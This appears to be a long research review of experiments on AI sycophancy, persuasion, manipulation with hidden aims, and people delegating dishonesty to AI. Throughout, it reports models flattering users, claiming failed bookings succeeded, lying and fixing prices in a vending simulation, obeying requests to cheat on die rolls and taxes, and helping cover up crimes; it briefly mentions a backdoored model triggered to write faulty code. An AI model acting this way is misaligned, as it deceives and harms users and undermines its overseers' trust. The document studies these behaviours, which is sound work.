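The results also depended on the type of audience. The members of the first audience had short biographies. When El and Zou instead described people only by characteristics such as age, income and education, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Llama spread less disinformation on social media after training with either audience.

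El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This closely matches the simulated result and suggests that training on simulated customers can make a model more persuasive to real ones. The test measured only which description made people more likely to buy, so it doesn't show that they believed the false claims. Real customers can also look up a product or return it, which would make lying less profitable than it was in the simulation.

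A goal given in a prompt can have similar effects. According to the newsletter *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lied and fixed prices while trying to maximise profit in a simulated year of running a vending machine business. After promising a customer a $3.50 refund, it considered keeping the money.

### Where sycophancy enters

Some sycophancy arises before models are trained on human preferences, the stage researchers often blame for it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, including "base" models that had only learned to predict text. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B."

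Counting changed answers is misleading here, because a confident model may be influenced without changing its answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. The lead of the right answer, measured in logarithms, is

ln(80/10) = 2.08.

If a user's claim moves the probabilities to 60% and 30%, the lead falls to ln(60/30) = 0.69. This is a push of 1.39, but the model keeps its answer. The same push would make a less confident model switch if it started at 50% and 30%, because its lead would be only 0.51. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the push separately from the lead.

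Every base model gave weight to claims in the question, and more weight to a professor's claims than to those of someone described as usually wrong. Some of this deference is sensible, and it evidently comes from the text the models learned to predict. Further training made models more likely to give in during a conversation. When the user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base version did. If the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they held firmly about as often as ones they held loosely. A model that was weighing evidence would have kept the firm ones more often. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how they give personal advice.

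Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, followed sycophancy through later stages. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when a claim called for correction or doubt, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was justified. The preference also depended on who was rating. For mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a collection that recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, raters chose it 2.3 points less often.

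The researchers then examined training in which another AI scores a model's answers against written criteria. They trained one small model with criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and another with criteria that played those values down. The first model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The result therefore shows that criteria emphasising values like empathy can teach a model to flatter, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

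The largest increase came after training. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Even a conversation with somebody else raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. A product that remembers its users could therefore be sycophantic even if its developer removed every flattering answer from the training data.

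### Attempts to fix the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training on thumbs-up feedback. The therapy model kept giving harmful advice even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did better on standard safety tests, so adding the examples mostly hid the problem.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A customer eventually discovers a missing ticket, but may never realise that the chatbot discouraged a trip because its booking tool was broken. In other settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline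 conversations that the judge had not removed.

Changing the reward works better when a machine can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of for pleasing a simulated rater, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Most personal advice can't be checked this way because it has no answer key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that rewarding truthfulness requires someone to define truth, and can accidentally favour deception that is harder to detect. Training for users' wellbeing raises the question from the football example of whether to go by what people want now or what they would want after more thought.

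*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more limited change, an objective that prevents training from increasing a model's agreement with users' opinions. Among the models that meet this condition, the objective selects the one that behaves most like the result of ordinary training, so most other behaviour should stay the same. But the findings of Yao and colleagues suggest that some deference exists before this training, and the limit would not remove it. The limit could also discourage deserved agreement unless its measure distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong.

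Examining a model's internal activity has not solved the problem either. Earlier researchers trained a model to write faulty programs after a secret trigger, and could detect those programs almost perfectly from its internal activity. When Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to their own programming model, which they had not deliberately trained to deceive, the method did little better than guessing.

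### Tests of current models

Most of these experiments used small models that anyone can retrain. Tests of commercial models show how the finished products behave, but usually not which part of training caused that behavior.

Sycophancy remains common in AI models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the researchers used 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

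Other faults seem to be fading faster than sycophancy. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian-language article for TechInsider, *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including sycophancy. Developers may find it easier to remove faults that users dislike than to remove sycophancy, which many users enjoy.

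Developers publish their own tests in "system cards", the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes a test in which the model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training to measure what the model can do, rather than what it will agree to do. This version outperformed Claude Opus 5 but fell a little short of Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test of long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on requests related to influence operations and about the same on mental health. Both influence tests mainly concern users who want to manipulate other people, so a model could do well on them and still flatter its own users.

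OpenAI's April 2026 results for GPT-5.5 were mixed. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model more often gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human, but less often made up tool results or passed off partial work as complete. OpenAI suspected that false alarms explained some of the changes, and Mowshowitz argued that a company should assume the worst until it has checked. He wants all developers to run each other's tests so that readers can compare models. OpenAI has since released newer models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for two of them.

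Even a shared test might not identify the most manipulative model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models in several environments and found that their ranking in one did not carry over to another. When models could gain by misrepresenting their plans, they deceived more if the rewards were higher and the user more permissive. When the task involved distorting facts, the difficulty of the manipulation mattered most.

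The choice of judge also limits what a test can measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses an AI judge to count how many of a model's replies to real participants contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. The researchers had checked the judge's accuracy only on conversations about public policy, so they focused this part of their analysis on that subject.

### Simulated people and recognisable tests

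Simulated users may be easier to influence than real ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes attempts to change the attitudes and votes of language models standing in for people, and reports that the models gave way too readily. It attributes this to training that teaches models to please and usually to play one character, a helpful assistant. Its remedy is to train them to reason like people with different personalities and to argue back. A model trained on overly compliant users may learn tactics that would fail on most people.

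Simulated users can be wrong in other ways. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes simulators that were deliberately distorted to test whether an evaluation would detect a bad one. One simulated user approves broken work, another excuses the mistakes of a favoured system, and a third ends the conversation before asking for corrections. All three could make a flattering or deceptive model look good. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) warns that simulated behaviour can look more faithful than it is, and recommends keeping records that others can check.

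It is hard to tell how results from small models apply to larger ones. A larger model can more often earn approval by giving a correct answer, so bluffing helps it less. In the repeat of Wen's experiment, a newer model given the full text learned to be accurate, which is some evidence for this. But a larger model might be better at noticing who is vulnerable and at hiding what it does.

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, which would make tests understate the danger. Tests can also miss bad behaviour when the model doesn't detect them. When only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, the model trained by Williams and colleagues scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions didn't contain the clues that triggered its bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend checking how a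 model responds to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

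## Experiments on how far AI changes people's beliefs and judgement

Simulated users can only suggest how people would react to a persuasive or flattering chatbot, so researchers have also run randomised experiments with people. In many of these, participants rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, spend a few minutes talking to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has a harmless conversation or none at all. If the final rating averages 60 after the persuasive conversation and 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. This might mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the others didn't move.

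### Political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults, which they believe to be the largest study of AI persuasion so far. Participants discussed a total of 707 political issues, each talking with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the chatbots moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message that participants read.

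The researchers compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different training after the text-prediction stage | 3.5 |
| Sending the candidate reply that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the text-prediction stage | 1.6 |
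| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to the participant had surprisingly little effect. Some chatbots received the participant's opening opinion and her reasons for it, and others also used details such as her age and party, but no method of tailoring added more than one point. This counts against the fear that AI will win people over by matching arguments to their profiles. It is weaker evidence against Susser and colleagues' worry about people being targeted at vulnerable moments, because the chatbots in these experiments couldn't choose when to approach anyone.

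Picking the most persuasive reply is a small version of the search that Dai feared. A second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would move the participant, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist could persuade people this well without a leading company's best model. The method also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers hadn't asked for falsehoods.

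Accuracy fell in other persuasive set-ups too. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points. Those chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

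The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but changed opinions no more than before. More likely, the number of claims matters, and a chatbot instructed to produce many of them runs out of accurate ones.

Elections are a harder test, because most voters have already heard a lot about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump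 voters 3.9 points towards her on a rating scale, which doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. The effect is still larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of it remained more than a month later.

In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that these chatbots also persuaded people mainly with factual claims that supported their side, and that the claims were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Correcting every error would not necessarily make the conversations fair, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, told AIhub.

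### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AIs were several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues for everyone and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

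| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

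No individual did better than the AI's average. Of the participants who disagreed with a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of people.

The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. At least for current models and political topics, this result gives little sign of a superhuman ability to find each listener's weak point.

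The experiment's rules widened the speed gap. Participants couldn't paste in text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster, and one who knew the voter personally might not need as many facts. The result also may not hold for speech, where the AI couldn't deliver 300 words in an instant.

In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, than people who had talked about something unrelated. The money was real, but the sums were very small. The firm's own campaigns for the charity had brought in about £36.50 per donor, and someone who gives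 up 21 pence of a bonus may be much harder to persuade to make a gift of that size.

### How long the effects last, and who would listen

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the same statements, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The people who had discussed the charity received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

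In the 2025 experiments on policy issues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The models and issues differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the effect of one conversation fades over some months and a little remains.

The lasting effect of 1.9 points could matter a great deal for people who talk to a chatbot every day. Ten conversations on the same side of an issue would move someone by 19 points if the effects added up, but by only 1.9 if each conversation just renewed the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research because their experiments weren't designed to measure the effect of repeated persuasion on one issue.

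Getting people to hold a long conversation is a further obstacle outside the laboratory. Participants in the 2026 study had signed up for paid surveys, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign sent a chatbot link to a million voters, and the 2% who held a full conversation moved by 10 points, the average movement across the million would be 0.2 points. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for an average of seven, so they evidently found the conversations somewhat interesting. The company behind a popular chatbot has an advantage over a campaign because people already bring the chatbot their own questions.

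All these participants rated policies, candidates or a charity, and people can change such ratings without changing their values. A woman may stop supporting a tax because a chatbot tells her that it raises little money, while her idea of fairness stays the same. Researchers would have to follow people for years to detect the value corruption that Dai described. The chatbots were also instructed to persuade, so the results show what an operator could do on purpose, and are a poor guide to how far an ordinary chatbot changes its users' opinions when nobody has asked it to.

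### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

A change of opinion doesn't show whether the influence was fair. Google DeepMind's experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* come closer to isolating manipulation. In them, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the investment task, participants divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, while Gemini 3 Pro secretly tried to push them towards one of them.

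The researchers divided participants into three groups. One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden aim and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a chatbot that had the same aim but was told not to deceive. The third read cards whose arguments also favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other chatbot. Yet the two chatbots changed policy beliefs about equally often, and both changed them more often than the cards did. On investments, the manipulative instructions made people more confident in a choice they already leaned towards, but didn't make them significantly more likely to reverse it or to stake their own bonus on it. On supplements, they did produce more reversals. Manipulative tactics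 therefore increased the chatbot's influence in some cases, but much less reliably than their frequency might suggest.

Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to change their minds when a chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it spoke badly of other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting.

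The results also differed between countries, most clearly between India and the other two, so a company can't rely on tests in Britain to protect users in India. Because both chatbots had a hidden aim, the experiments don't show how much harm such chatbots do compared with an honest adviser.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a smaller trial that did include an honest adviser. In it, 233 people discussed purchases or emotional problems, such as quarrels, with one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to benefit the user, a second had a hidden aim, and a third had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants were significantly susceptible to the agents with hidden aims, and the one without the tactics could be as effective as the one with them. If the groups were equal, each agent had fewer than 80 participants,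 so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between those two. But its results agree with DeepMind's that a chatbot with a hidden aim can influence people without being given a list of tactics.

Neither set of experiments could put participants at serious risk. DeepMind's researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the civic organisations that asked for donations, and explained this to participants afterwards. People might be more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus staked on an imaginary fund, but they might also be less careful with an adviser they have trusted for a year.

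### Flattery and quarrels

An AI can flatter people without having a hidden aim. After testing 11 sycophantic models, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a quarrel whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, though they didn't know about the verdict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The flattering AI in this experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

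Participants rated how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. In the imagined quarrels, those who read the flattering reply scored 2.04 and 1.53 points higher than those who read the critical one. In the conversations about real quarrels, the difference was 1.04. Flattery also made participants less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.49 in the real ones. The effects were weakest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

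The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the explanation. If a chatbot talks to the woman with the job offer only about her ambitions and courage, she may never consider that her friend could be right, or sad to lose her.

Participants rated replies from the AI that had this effect as 9% to 15% better, trusted that AI more, and said they were about 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention to return, which the researchers recorded after one session. A study would need to run for months to find out whether people who receive flattery actually return more often or stop asking their friends.

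The experiments compared praise with criticism, so they don't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but readers often took neutrality as approval. In the real quarrels, nobody could be sure who was at fault. Some participants may have been right at the start, and a critical chatbot would have made their judgement worse. The imagined quarrels partly avoid this problem because a community had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong.

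### The same ability on both sides of a conspiracy theory

AI persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Even committed believers became less convinced, and participants' belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned also fell.

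Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, pointed out that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. He thinks the needs that draw people to such theories remain. But a fall of this size is striking for beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change, and it doesn't seem to depend on one particular design. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, found that the effect persisted under most of the changes.

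Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the same method could increase belief in conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an AI fact-check. The first three experiments used different versions of the chatbot and had 800 to 1,100 participants each.

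| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued against the theories than when it argued for them, until the researchers intervened to favour the truth. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, and participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In the first experiment, however, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

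The same ability serves both purposes because the chatbot in these conversations makes many specific claims that bear on the person's own reasons, and answers each objection. A participant who hears that a document or a measurement contradicts her theory usually can't check it before the next claim arrives, whether or not that evidence exists. In the 2026 contest with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

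The instruction to be accurate helped by reducing the chatbot's false claims. When the standard model argued for a theory, 22.8% of its main factual claims were clearly false without the instruction, compared with 5.9% with it. Even with the instruction, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. The remaining falsehoods may explain part of this increase. The rest presumably came from true statements chosen to support a false conclusion, like the two true statements the meditation app used to keep a customer.

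### Protections

Governments and companies often propose labels that tell people when a message comes from an AI. One of the imagined-quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues tested such a label with 801 people. All the replies came from an AI, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. Participants who were told that the replies came from an AI trusted their source less and rated them lower. But the label did not significantly change how far flattery convinced participants that they were in the right. Other researchers have also found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. Readers evidently don't discount what they read just because they trust its source less, though labels may still be worth having for other reasons, such as revealing that a supposed friend is an AI.

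Warnings have been tested less directly. Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still shifted their views. Because every participant knew this, the results can't show how much knowing it helped. A general warning is also of little use to people who can't tell which claims are false. It might work better against flattery, because a user who asks about a dispute can at least check whether the chatbot has said anything in the other person's defence.

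Having a second assistant correct the first looks more promising. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, after the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and GPT-4o rebutted its false claims one by one in another conversation. Among participants whose first chatbot had no safeguards, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Among those who had talked to the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below that level.

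This gives some support to Christiano's hope that a person's own AI could defend her against an equally capable attacker. However, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory received the correction, so there was no comparison group. The researchers' admission that they had misled people may explain much of the correction's effect. The second AI also had an easy task, because it responded straight afterwards and could concentrate on factual claims known to be false. Dai was more worried about sincere-sounding moral arguments, which can't be fact-checked, and a correction can't help a user who never suspects that she needs one.

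Operators can protect people without any effort from the user. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the rise in conspiracy belief by roughly two-thirds, and Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. These safeguards protect people from users who misuse a well-run chatbot, but not from an operator who wants to mislead them, because the operator writes the instructions.

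Shorter and slower replies might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to such replies, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, nearly a third, though their aim was to find out why it was persuasive rather than to protect users. A user could get part of this benefit by asking for brief answers and taking her time over them, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

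## Experiments on cheating and responsibility when people delegate to AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which are the main evidence on how many people would let an AI tell a lie that they wouldn't tell themselves. The payoff model of the woman with the damp cellar can't show this.

### Rolling a die for money

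Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules that set the number to report for each roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always sixes. The rest set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

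| Method | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a false number | 95% |
| Rules | Write down which false number to report | About 75% |
| Example data | Choose examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| General goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 205 people had to report the rolls themselves, while another 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment. The researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people, but about the same share delegated with each of the three. Participants evidently didn't delegate to get cover for cheating, although many of them cheated once they had it.

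The 15% figure should be read with caution because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. A participant who turned the dial at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing the honest one. Some people may have chosen a middle setting because it seemed a reasonable compromise. The researchers found the same pattern in the amounts reported, but a careless middle setting raises those too.

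Some evidence suggests that people did think about the dial. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with Rahwan and Köbis, mentions follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann. People were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse.

### Profiting from a lie without stating it

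Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. If they give a machine a vague goal, they can profit from a lie without spelling it out. In an interview, Rahwan contrasts telling someone exactly how to falsify a tax form with asking them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

The results fit this explanation, since cheating increased as the instructions became less explicit. But honesty also fell by 20 percentage points among people who wrote rules, even though they had to spell out the false numbers. The researchers had not expected this, and vagueness can't explain it. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest rule than to enter a false number repeatedly. The researchers also asked participants about feelings such as guilt but found no clear pattern in the answers, so the explanation based on vagueness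 is supported only by how people behaved.

Delegating to another person can provide similar cover. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who appointed someone to share out money tended to choose those who would give away the least. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

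### Asking in plain words

Most people instruct a chatbot in ordinary language, as they would a colleague, so the researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a chatbot and a person. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules and far below the share with the dial. Independent raters judged that 40% did. Participants did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person.

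The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. They paid a 35% tax on the income they declared, which went to the Red Cross, and kept everything they hid. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%. This gap is small, but in a real tax system it would cut revenue by about 2.5%. The analysis covered 695 people. The researchers excluded another 257 whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

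These results suggest that people don't become much more willing to request a lie just because a machine will tell it. The form of the instruction seems to matter more, and people can also give vague goals to other people. For example, a manager who tells her staff only to hit a sales target leaves them to decide what to say to customers. But AI could still increase dishonesty if it carries out more dishonest requests than people would, or if people delegate more often because AI is cheap.

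### Who carries out the order

The researchers gave the die-roll instructions to 975 other people and to language models to compare their obedience. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the instruction's author wanted, so they could lose money by refusing to cheat, but they fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of the plainly dishonest instructions across the die-roll and tax tasks. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. The models also complied when they received instructions meant for people, so the wording did not cause the difference.

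The gap was narrower in the tax task. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues break down the outcomes of 145 requests to declare no income.

| Income declared | Human agents | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 35% |
| Some | 39% | 4% |
| None | 26% | 61% |

The models were as likely as people to declare all the income. When the models didn't, they nearly always hid all of it, whereas people often hid only part.

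Suppose 1,000 people delegate their tax returns, and 100 of them ask to declare nothing. At these rates, human agents would fully obey 26 of those requests and AI models 61. If AI were so cheap that twice as many people delegated, the models would file 122 such returns, even if people were no more willing to ask. Real accountants might refuse more often than these human agents, since they could lose their licences.

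### Telling the model not to cheat

The researchers tested three warnings. One said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited misreporting. They placed each warning either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's message.

In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any of these warnings. The other three models still complied with requests to cheat most of the time, unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the other warnings also worked fairly well at the end of the user's message, except with Llama. The reminder that misreporting income is dishonest had no detectable effect when it was placed in the standing instructions.

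Someone who wants to cheat won't add a prohibition to their own request. A company could attach one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would need a separate prohibition for each kind of lie, since a rule about tax returns wouldn't cover a lie about a damp cellar. General warnings would be much easier to use, but they were less reliable in the experiments.

### Newer models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison between people and machines with models from 2026. The nearest recent test is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits, even when this meant helping to cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted.

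Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore one of the most obedient models in the die-roll task but one of the few that resisted in this one. A model trained to refuse serious crimes may still comply with a request to misreport a die roll. A single refusal rate for each generation of models would hide such differences. The 2026 test used an invented scenario, which its designers pursued after Gemini 2.5 Flash covered up the crimes in an initial trial. Its figures therefore don't show how often models cover up crimes in real companies.

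Some newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that such reasoning made models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families more honest in a set of moral dilemmas. However, the models made their own choices in these dilemmas, and a model that chooses to be honest may still obey a user who tells it to lie.

AI agents increasingly work in groups, which the die-roll and tax tasks did not test. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) places agents based on seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in teams with a planted teammate that cheats and justifies it, handles the same problem honestly, or says nothing.

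### Advice that encourages lying

People also ask an AI for advice and then act themselves. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether AI advice makes people more or less honest. They paid 367 people to write advice for or against honesty, addressed to someone about to report a die roll, and trained GPT-J, a small open model, on that advice. Another 1,817 people then rolled a die in private and reported the number, most of them after reading one piece of advice. A report was worth between £0.50 and £3, but only one participant in ten received this money.

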